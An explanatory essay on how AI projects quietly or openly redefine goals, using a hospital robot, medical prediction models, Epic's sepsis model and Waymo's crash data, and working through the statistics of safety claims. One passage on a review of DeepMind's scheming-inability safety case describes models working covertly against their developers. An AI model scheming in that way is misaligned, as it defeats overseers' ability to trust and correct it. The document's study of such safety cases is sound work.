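# How AI programs redefine their goals when systems fall short, and which safety claims still hold

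## What success criteria and safety claims are made of

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) usually announce what a system will do before anyone knows whether it can. For example, a car maker might promise a car that drives itself, or a hospital might commission software to detect a disease earlier than its doctors do. If the system falls short, the organisation can cancel it, keep working on it, or change the goal. Changing the goal is often sensible, but by then somebody has usually made claims about the system's safety and reliability based on the old goal, and people may keep relying on them. Which claims still hold depends on what changed.

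Suppose a company sells a hospital a delivery robot and promises that it will work "anywhere in the building, unattended". In full, the promise is that by the end of the year the robot will carry medicines and blood samples anywhere in the building, with nobody accompanying it, and that at least 98 of every 100 deliveries will reach the right ward within 20 minutes. This promise has six parts and is a success criterion, the standard that the people running a program use to judge whether it has succeeded. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm more often than a stated rate. It has the same parts except the deadline, and it needs supporting evidence.

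| Part | Success criterion | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry medicines and blood samples | The same |
| Conditions of use | Anywhere in the building | The same |
| Human role | None | None |
| Measure | Deliveries that reach the right ward within 20 minutes | Trips on which the robot injures someone |
| Threshold | At least 98 in 100 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Deadline | End of the year | None |
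| Evidence | | 30,000 test trips without an injury |

The test uses 30,000 trips because completing that many without an injury would give the company roughly 95% confidence that the true injury rate is below one in 10,000, provided that future trips resemble the test trips. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of completing 30,000 trips without an injury would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%.

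Engineers in dangerous industries write down the whole argument for a system's safety in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system's retirement. If they do this badly, the safety case becomes a bureaucratic rubber stamp, which the field calls "paper safety". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The robot's limit of one injury in 10,000 trips is an objective. The building and the absent attendant are part of the scope, and the argument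 does not apply outside that scope.

### Changing one part at a time

Now suppose the robot disappoints, and the company starts to edit the promise. What can the hospital still conclude from the 30,000 trips?

First, the company could change the task by giving up on medicines and samples and having the robot haul linen. A full linen cage weighs far more than a box of vials, so the robot needs a longer distance to stop, and the hospital can learn little about heavy loads from incident-free trips with light ones. A maker can make this change by rewriting the product's intended use, meaning the purpose and users it declares for the product. Regulators test a product for its intended use, so if the label lists only linen, nobody checks whether samples survive the ride. A nurse in a hurry may still put samples on top of the linen. Users do sometimes use products in unsuitable ways. *The Fallacy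 of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a press report that Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images.

Raji and colleagues also think "fitness for a product's intended use" is an incomplete definition of a working product, because some intended uses are impossible. They think the same of defining it by whether it meets its vendor's performance claims, because a vendor can choose a specification too weak to solve the customer's problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes two separate checks that engineers use. Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation tests whether it fulfils its purpose where people will use it. If a system fails verification, a company can rewrite the specification so that it passes, but a hospital ward that relies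 on the system for medicines will still be waiting for them.

Next the company confines the robot to the ground-floor corridors at night. This changes its operating conditions, which are the places, hours, speeds, weather or patients it was designed for. (For vehicles, engineers call these the "operational design domain".) The robot is probably safe there, because it has worked everywhere in the building and these corridors are the easiest part. But if only 3,000 of the 30,000 test trips took place there at night, then by the same arithmetic those trips alone rule out only injury rates above one in 1,000, a claim ten times weaker. To keep the old figure, the company has to argue that empty corridors are no more dangerous than crowded ones. Somebody should check that argument, because at night the lights are dim and a patient who falls may lie there longer.

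Narrowing the conditions is still respectable engineering. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers who cannot show enough safety within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. The vehicle should also detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, so a ground-floor robot needs some way to detect that a lift has taken it upstairs. The British standards body, BSI (2023), uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real conditions a system may meet in service, which can include some that its designers left out, such as a burst pipe on the ground floor.

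Specialists disagree about whether anyone can usefully state the conditions for general-purpose AI models. Buhl and colleagues accept open-ended public use as a context. They sketch an inability argument, in which the model is safe enough, whatever people ask of it, because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm. Khlaaf and West hold that nobody can assess safety in the abstract and that a claim needs a specific application in a defined environment. The inability argument avoids the need to list every use, but it covers only the harms that the developer tested for and holds only while the model remains unable to cause them.

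Test results can also mislead when a person helped produce them. Suppose the hospital learns that a technician walked behind the robot during the tests and pressed the stop button 40 times. The 30,000 clean trips are then evidence about the robot and technician together. If even four of those stops each prevented an injury, the robot alone would have exceeded its limit of one injury per 10,000 trips. Conversely, adding a porter to a robot that passed its tests alone probably doesn't weaken the safety claim, but it removes most of the reason for buying the robot.

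SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives car engineers a standard scale for this, from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human driver constantly watches the road and stays responsible. At level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over, but the system works only within what the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, calls "limited service areas". At level 5, it works on all roads and in all conditions. A level describes the roles the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of how well they perform them. It applies to the feature in use, not the car, so a brand name such as Tesla's Autopilot doesn't specify a level. The promised robot is roughly a level 4 machine with the hospital as its service area. If a porter has to watch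 it all the way, it becomes a level 2 machine, even if its software hasn't changed.

A change of measure is harder to spot, since the headline figure can look the same. Suppose the company switches from counting deliveries that reach the right ward within 20 minutes to counting completed trips. A robot that takes insulin to the laundry would then be counted, because it completed a trip. The new measure has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure reflects what people want to know. In machine learning, the same problem can arise before testing. Developers train a model to predict some quantity, its target variable, and need data on that quantity. If the robot's makers want it to avoid crowds but train it on staff badge swipes, it will learn to avoid badge swipes, which don't register patients and visitors because they have no badges.

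Some measures have made a system look better than it was. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its machine translation from Chinese to English was as accurate as a human's. Raji and colleagues recount that outside researchers then judged whole documents, with the context of neighbouring sentences, and found that the system no longer matched human translators. A change of measure is at least easy to undo if the company has kept its logs, because anyone with the arrival times can recalculate the old figure.

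Lowering a threshold can change the verdict without any change in the evidence. A threshold of 98 in 100 allows two deliveries in every hundred to go astray or arrive late, while a threshold of 90 in 100 allows ten. For safety functions, engineers use Safety Integrity Levels, which Khlaaf and West reproduce. Each level down allows ten times as many failures, so a level 3 function may fail 0.01% to 0.1% of the times it is needed, and a level 2 function 0.1% to 1%. Khlaaf and West argue that society, through its legislatures and regulators, must decide how much risk to accept, and the developer's safety case must then demonstrate that the system stays within that limit. They fault Google DeepMind for a safety policy in which the safety case helps to set the limit. Their objection matters in practice because a developer who sets the limit and also writes the safety case can turn a fail into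 a pass without changing the system.

Moving the deadline does the least damage, because the safety claim doesn't depend on when the robot meets its goal. But the claim can become outdated during the delay. If the robot meets its goal in June instead of December, by then its software has been updated and the hospital has opened a new wing. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case for an AI model includes an allowance for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and another for extra training. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its developers. It recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for how long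 such a safety case stays valid, and that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers were worried that the developer would meanwhile be working to add many of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking.

### Quiet redefinition and open revision

Any of these six changes can be made openly or quietly. In an open revision, the people responsible announce, date and explain the change to a success criterion, and they keep the old criterion available for comparison. In a quiet redefinition, nobody says that the criterion has changed, so readers take results under the new criterion for results under the old one. This can happen without a lie. For example, "The robot now completes 99% of its deliveries" may be true of a robot that works only on the ground floor with a porter beside it.

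Revising a goal is a normal part of good design, because the first understanding of a problem is often wrong. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025), a study of clinical tools whose goals shifted during development, notes that designers routinely revisit their goals as research, prototypes and conversations with users correct their picture of the problem. Suppose the robot's engineers follow the porters for a week and discover that medicines arrive late because they sit in the pharmacy waiting for a signature. A robot that can go anywhere would not help. If the company builds an electronic sign-off system instead, it will have abandoned its original goal but dealt with the hospital's problem.

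Now suppose instead that the robot cannot work the lifts. The company limits it to the ground floor, and the wards upstairs wait as long as they did before. The engineers have learned something about their robot but nothing new about the hospital. This suggests testing any changed goal by asking whether anyone reconsidered the original problem, or whether they left it unsolved and stopped mentioning it. Continuing to mention the problem matters as much as reconsidering it. If a company writes "the robot does not serve the upper floors, and porters still carry those deliveries", the problem remains unsolved, but others can see that it still needs work. Kernahan and colleagues would have developers define success, and the signs that should make them stop, before design begins, so that everyone has something to compare a later goal with.

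The test is easy to apply to a Dutch case that involved no AI. In April 2020 the government announced a contact-tracing app, the Coronamelder, because the municipal health services could not keep up with COVID-19 contact tracing. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, tracked the app's stated purpose through policy documents and parliamentary debates. At first officials wanted the app to reduce the tracers' workload, and spoke of needing 60% uptake. Within about a month they were describing it as an addition to the tracers' work. When an advisory committee asked for criteria of success and failure, the health minister replied that the purpose was to alert contacts quickly, including those whom patients could not remember, as if that had always been the aim. By November, 22.5% of the population had downloaded the app. The minister now judged it by speed,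 and on that measure it did very well, since 99.8% of the people it alerted had not yet had a call from a tracer.

Speed was a real benefit, and officials had discussed it in public as early as April. The government also had a decent reason for changing course. Apple and Google, whose phone software the app relied on, permitted only designs with decentralised storage, and an app of that kind could not share the personal data that the tracers needed. The minister could have explained this to parliament and reported the 60% alongside the 22.5%. Instead, the tracers' overload became what Siffels and Sharon call an "orphan problem", one that prompts a project and then drops out of it. The health services built a second app to deal with the overload, but it came out nine months after the first and never attracted the same attention or investment.

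Critics of a technology can miss a change like this as easily as its promoters if they assume the technology works. Raji and colleagues call this assumption the fallacy of AI functionality. People debate whether a system is fair, transparent or open to misuse, and skip the question of whether it does its job. The paper collects 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, and also mentions a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. The hospital's ethics committee would make the same mistake if it discussed the privacy of patients whom the robot films and the future of the porters' jobs without asking whether the robot can get through the fire doors. AI has become far more capable since 2022, and the paper's dismissal of worries about highly capable systems as "extremely premature" is harder to defend now. But a capable system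 can still fail at the particular job someone bought it for, so a committee that is told the robot works should ask which job it did, on which floors, and who was walking behind it.

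## Replacing a medical task with one the data allow

The task that medical software performs can change before any code is written, when developers look for past data on the target variable. Hospitals keep records to treat and bill patients, so the quantity that doctors care about is often missing. Developers then train the model on a proxy, the closest quantity in the records, and end up with a tool that performs a related but different task.

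Doctors cannot find a definite physical cause in about 95% of patients with lower back pain, which makes it hard to tell who should have which treatment. *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients* (Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch project to help clinicians choose between surgery, pain treatment by an anaesthetist, rehabilitation, and little more than advice. Ideally, the models would have predicted which treatment would help each patient most, but the records of the spine centre in Groningen did not contain that information. They did contain the decisions of the physician assistants who had sorted patients among the four routes before the first consultation, so the researchers trained their models to predict those decisions instead.

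By then the original goal was out of reach. The researchers write that they could not conclude whether patients had gone to the most beneficial treatment, or whether the treatment had worked. But they also wanted to know whether models predict better when they can use the text of referral letters. They could test that with almost any target variable, as long as it stayed the same with and without the letters. Adding the letters raised the best model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.36 to 0.54 on 200 test patients. In the abstract, the researchers concluded that letters make such systems more accurate "in suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", but they had not measured whether the suggested treatments were optimal.

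The letters probably helped because they often contain a request. The two most useful facts the software extracted from them were the referring doctor's requests for anaesthesiology and for rehabilitation. A model can therefore improve by learning that the assistants tend to grant requests. This would be useful for planning the clinic's staffing, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor asked for the wrong thing. The researchers also warn in the abstract that their models are too inaccurate for clinical use. The warning is fair, but a reader would conclude from it that the tool needs more accuracy, when it first needs follow-up data on how the patients fared.

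### Three projects out of ten

Kernahan and colleagues found this sequence in three projects, including the back-pain models. They searched two databases for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 about clinical decision tools that use the free text in electronic health records. The search returned 72 records, or 54 without duplicates, and 10 articles described developing such a model. For each article, Kernahan and colleagues worked out the ideal target variable from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the one the developers had used. In three articles, the two clearly did not match. All three teams discussed the mismatch in their papers but continued building their models.

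One of the other two projects comes from Queensland, Australia, where public hospitals sort specialist referrals into three urgency categories, with appointments due within a month, three months or a year. The state health service has written criteria for this, but clinicians do not always follow them. Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*, wanted software that would apply the criteria consistently to ear, nose and throat referrals and save specialists some reading. A proper test required referrals sorted strictly by the criteria, but relabelling all 17,378 referrals in their data would have cost too much. Instead, they scored each method by how often it agreed with the categories busy clinicians had already assigned. The best method agreed 53.8% of the time, compared with about 33% for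 random sorting and about 44% for putting every referral in the largest category.

A score like this can count against a method for doing the job well. Under the criteria, every adult referred with a lump in the head or neck belongs in the most urgent group. The software put all 101 such referrals there, while clinicians had put 24 of them in slower groups. On those 24 referrals the software followed the criteria to the letter and lost marks for it. (Some of the clinicians may have had good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses.)

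Kernahan and colleagues describe this model as trained on the past decisions, which slightly overstates the problem. The winning method compared the medical terms in each referral with keywords from the criteria, and it was chosen over the other methods for its agreement with the past decisions. Still, agreement with inconsistent decisions is an odd way to choose the most consistent method.

The remaining project concerned depression, which affects up to 20% of people with cancer and which their doctors often miss. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) set out to identify vulnerable patients early. They trained their model to predict a recorded diagnosis of depression within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Only 437 of their 16,159 patients (2.7%) had one. This figure is not strictly comparable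 with the 20%, because the researchers excluded anyone diagnosed in the previous year, but they accept that many cases went unrecorded. The training data counted patients with unnoticed depression as not depressed. The model therefore learned to recognise the patients whom doctors diagnose, although the project began out of concern for those they miss.

The same gap makes the test results hard to interpret. At one setting, the model flagged 1,417 of 5,387 test patients, 98 of whom had a recorded diagnosis. The other 1,319 count as false alarms, though some may well have been depressed. Without interviewing them, nobody can tell whether the model is poor or is decent but was scored against poor records. The team also tried two other proxies. Antidepressant prescriptions gave about the same accuracy, and referrals to mental health professionals gave less.

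To find out what justified continuing the work, Kernahan and colleagues read the three articles sentence by sentence, marked every goal they found, and sorted those that had replaced earlier goals into three kinds.

The first kind of replacement goal is part of the clinical goal. The Queensland and depression projects both aimed for better and faster decisions, but their data could not support better ones, so they pursued speed. But speed may depend on quality, because a specialist who has to recheck every category saves no time. Neither team discussed this. The second kind is technical, like the question about referral letters in Groningen. The researchers there implicitly assumed that the improvement would carry over once somebody had collected the right data. The third kind is the developers' own goal of publishing something new. All three teams did so, and other researchers need reports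 of tools that fell short. But a result can be published even if the tool does not work for patients, so this goal gives nobody a reason to stop.

Kernahan and colleagues then compared each team's short description of its tool with what the tool did. They judged the back-pain description inaccurate, because the model did not suggest optimal treatments, and the other two accurate but misleading. The Queensland team wrote of categorising referrals "based on clinical prioritization criteria", but their abstract did not mention that they had no correctly sorted referrals to test against. De Hond and colleagues wrote of patients at risk for depression, where "at risk of a recorded diagnosis" would have been exact, although their abstract does call for a better outcome label. These are mild cases of quiet redefinition because anyone who reads a whole article will find the change, but a hospital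 manager comparing ten products from their abstracts will miss it.

The three-in-ten figure cannot show how common the practice is. Even if the ten articles were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They were not a random sample, because the search covered only 18 months and only tools that process text from health records, and Kernahan and colleagues state that they cannot infer prevalence. They also lacked full access to the datasets and relied on what each team disclosed, so a team that did not disclose a bad target variable would have been counted among the seven articles with no observed problem. They did not follow any of the tools into use, so they have no evidence on whether these three would have failed on a ward or harmed anyone.

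### What 90% accuracy would be worth

Suppose a much better back-pain model predicts the clinic's past referrals correctly 90% of the time, and that 70% of those referrals were right. If the model's errors fall evenly on right and wrong referrals, 1,000 patients divide as follows.

| | Model repeats the referral | Model departs from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past referral was right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
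| Past referral was wrong | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model picks the right treatment for the 630 patients in the top left. It may also do so for some of the 30 in the bottom right, where it disagreed with a wrong referral, but with four treatments to choose from, it may have chosen another wrong one. So it is right for 63% to 66% of patients, a little worse than the staff it learned from.

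The 100 misses may not be spread evenly across right and wrong referrals. If all 100 fell on patients whose referral was right, the model would be right for only 600 patients. If all 100 fell on wrong referrals, and the model found the right treatment each time, it would be right for 800. A model with 90% accuracy on past referrals could therefore choose the right treatment for anywhere from 60% to 80% of patients, and the clinic's own 70% is in the middle of that range. The hospital can conclude that the model will usually do what its staff would have done for similar patients, but not whether it chooses better or worse than they do. A safety claim that the model sends at most 10% of patients to the wrong treatment would be false in every version of the example, because the error rate is at least 20%.

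In practice nobody would know the 70% either. A patient's record shows how she did on the treatment she had, but the right treatment also depends on how she would have done on the others. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between what decision makers want predicted and what developers put in the data. He considers it a more pervasive source of bias than unrepresentative data, which are usually blamed.

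Accurate predictions of real outcomes can still mislead once doctors act on them. For example, a model might correctly predict that frail patients do badly after a certain operation, so surgeons stop offering it to them. If the operation had been helping, these patients now do badly because they don't get it, and the model still looks accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that some models that harm patients in this way are still good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. They conclude that researchers have to evaluate a decision tool against its final aim.

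Hospitals have used a tool with a bad proxy on a large scale. Kernahan and colleagues cite an American program, trained on past insurance claims, that used predicted costs to find patients with high care needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that the program predicted costs well but ranked Black patients as less needy than they were, because American health care spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs could not have revealed the disparity, because those predictions were accurate.

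### Predicting sepsis, or predicting its treatment

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Doctors need to treat it early, when it is hardest to recognise. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals switched it on.

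Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and got 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

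Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis as whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that target learns to predict that a doctor is about to recognise sepsis or has just done so. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, because a hospital has no use for them.

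Later work supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which the original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. The original model also used antibiotics as an input.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis and said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. This difference matters because Epic's figure could be correct for its own target and still not show how well the model did what hospitals wanted, which was to warn a doctor who had not yet noticed the sepsis.

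Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own patients, and its new target is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new model outperformed the old one at all four systems. Its performance was at least as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported at its own test sites, except at Michigan, where it was slightly lower. When the researchers measured the model against the first time a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

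The new target still depends partly on doctors. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts an infection as suspected only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated sepsis is never counted as a case. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria within their first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases. An alert set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there. At the same setting, 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the health system.

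The study by Dutta and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. They ran the new model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and evaluated the same scores against three official definitions.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
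| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Dutta and colleagues published all three results. A vendor could report only the 0.94, much as a drug company might switch a trial's main outcome after seeing the data, and its brochure would still be accurate. The study's results on timing are also mixed. On the Sepsis-3 definition, the model performed just as well when the researchers discarded scores from after an order for cultures or antibiotics. But when they discarded all scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which is often an early sign that a doctor is worried, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

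By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The 2026 results are evidence about the new model, so hospitals still using the old one can't rely on them. Neither 2026 study tested whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that they might, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after staff began receiving alerts based on Epic's model. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes, so the drop could partly reflect staff recording milder cases as sepsis.

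### A project that stopped

An organisation can also abandon a tool that falls short. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson, IBM's question-answering system, in its campaign to end cancer. The centre planned an adviser that would read patients' records and the medical literature and suggest treatments. The University of Texas System's audit office (2016), in *Special Review of Procurement Procedures Related to the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center Oncology Expert Advisor Project*, found that the centre had spent about $62 million on a system that no doctor was using to treat patients. The centre had meanwhile moved to new record software, and nobody had connected the adviser to it.

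The auditors examined the project's contracts and payments, and expressly gave no opinion on the system's scientific basis or on what it could do. Their review is good evidence that the project did not deliver the promised product. People often cite the project as proof that Watson gave bad medical advice, but the review provides no evidence about how safe or accurate the advice would have been.

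### Partial tools and the full diagnostic task

A tool that does part of a job can be worth having. If Queensland's clinicians had seen the software's suggestions, they might have looked again at the 24 patients with lumps whom they had placed in slower groups. In the cases it caught, the new Epic model typically issued a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. If staff act on the warnings and are not overwhelmed by false alarms, a partial tool could save many people, though this still needs testing in a trial.

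Some developers have also found records that contain the answer they need. *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening* (2025) describes software that, like the Groningen project's, reads family doctors' referral letters and sorts patients before their first appointment. But the researchers trained this software on the patients' eventual diagnoses, such as rheumatoid arthritis or fibromyalgia. Their models put high-risk patients nearer the front of the queue than the manual system had, and worked in several hospitals. A diagnosis is still a doctor's judgement, but the specialist makes it after examining the patient, and it is much closer to what a triage nurse wants to know than an earlier triage decision is.

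For sepsis, the comparison is with TREWS, a warning system that Johns Hopkins developed with continuing input from nurses and intensive care doctors. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a prospective study at several sites found lower sepsis mortality and earlier antibiotics with TREWS. The commentary attributes much of this to clinicians' involvement. But it concedes that TREWS also differs from Epic's first model in its training data, target and hospital support, so nobody can say which difference led to the better results.

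The most ambitious systems now attempt diagnosis from start to finish. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes Microsoft AI's study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* that month. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

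These are large margins on the task that doctors care about. The journal's cases come with a known final diagnosis, so the researchers could score the system on the disease itself rather than on a stand-in such as a billing code or a colleague's earlier opinion. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO is better than generalist physicians at diagnosing cases like these when it gets answers to its questions and the results of its tests. It does not yet show which treatment would help the patient most, which was the question from Groningen, or whether patients live longer or recover sooner. A simulated patient also answers every question that the case file covers, while on a ward some patients are too confused to answer and some go home before the blood test.

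## Narrowing where and when the system may operate

When a self-driving car falls short, its task usually stays the same, unlike that of a sepsis model that learns to predict treatment. The car is still meant to carry people along roads, but the goal narrows from driving anywhere to driving on certain streets, in certain weather and at certain speeds. The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its crash data and took its driverless cars off freeways in November 2026.

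Developers have good engineering reasons to limit where and when a system operates. A car at 65 miles per hour needs almost five times the braking distance it needs at 30, so it has to recognise an obstacle much earlier. Snow covers lane markings. Starting on slow, dry streets lets a developer find the software's mistakes where they do less damage. Staying in one city allows more thorough testing, because engineers learn more about its junctions from a million miles driven there than from a million spread over 20 cities. Waymo expands in steps. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo drove autonomously on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

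But a developer who narrows the conditions usually has a safety record from the wider ones, and wants to keep using it.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a fleet drives in several conditions, such as dry streets, wet streets and freeways. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the share of its miles in each condition, and r₁, r₂ and so on the failure rate in each. The overall failure rate R is the weighted sum:

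R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

No rate can be negative, so no single term can be larger than R. The rate in a condition with share w is therefore at most R/w, which it reaches if every failure occurred in that condition. For example, if a fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles overall and does 5% of its driving in rain, its crash rate in rain could be anything from zero to 10 per million miles.

How well the old average still applies depends on how much of the driving the developer keeps. If the developer stops operating in rain and keeps the other 95%, the rate on dry roads can be at most 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53 per million, so the old average is still nearly right. If it keeps only a condition that made up 5% of the driving, the old average gives customers very little information.

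An operator that records failures by condition can do better than this worst case. Waymo's safety data page gives separate figures for injury crashes in five cities, regardless of fault, alongside rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
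| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's overall rate is the weighted sum of the city rates: 0.34 × 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.08 × 0.52 + 0.03 × 0.81 = 0.67. The overall 82% reduction also depends on the mix of cities. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same total distance. If Waymo left San Francisco, its reduction across the other four cities would be about 73%, even if its cars drove just as safely as before. For a passenger in Los Angeles, that city's 65% figure is more relevant than the overall 82%.

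### When there have been no failures

The calculation behind the hospital robot's 30,000 trips uses what statisticians call the rule of three. After n miles without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, because at that rate the chance of no failures in n miles is about e^(−3), or 5%.

Ten million failure-free miles therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3 per million miles. If a company then restricts its cars to conditions in which they drove only a fifth of those miles, the bound rises to 1.5 per million, because only two million miles now count as evidence. The robot's claim weakened on the ground floor at night for the same reason.

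The company needs another eight million failure-free miles in the conditions it kept to restore the old figure, unless it can show that those conditions are no more dangerous than the ones it dropped.

In Waymo's own data, its cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death in Atlanta, which the company shows as a 100% reduction. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.22, so the cars could still be worse than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries. In Los Angeles the cars also had none, over 67.1 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045 and the human rate is 0.15, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

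### Dropping the conditions where the failures happened

Developers often learn which conditions to exclude by watching where the system fails. This is sensible, but it makes the system's record in the remaining conditions look better than it should.

Suppose a fleet has eight failures in 10 million miles, a rate of 0.8 per million. Six of them happened on freeways, which made up four million of the miles. The company drops freeways, recalculates from the remaining two failures in six million miles, and announces a rate of 0.33 per million. The new rate is less than half the old one, but it comes from the same driving record and doesn't show that the system has improved.

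Possibly, but two failures are too few to tell. Even if the company had planned from the start to count only streets, two failures in six million miles would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 1.05 per million miles, which is higher than the 0.8 the company began with.

The company also chose what to drop after seeing the failures. If freeways were no more dangerous than streets, six or more of the eight failures would happen on freeways about 5% of the time. A company that looked only at freeways might reasonably rule out chance. But engineers looking for a pattern will also check night driving, rain, left turns and city centres. If they check five unrelated conditions, each covering 40% of the miles, the chance that at least one looks this bad by luck is about 23%. The company would then drop that condition, and the failure rate afterwards would be about 0.8 again.

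The 0.33 figure is a hypothesis, and the company needs new street miles to test it. Nine million miles without a failure would support a claim that the rate is at most 0.33. But if the true rate is 0.33, the company should expect about three failures over that distance, so it will probably need to drive further or make a weaker claim.

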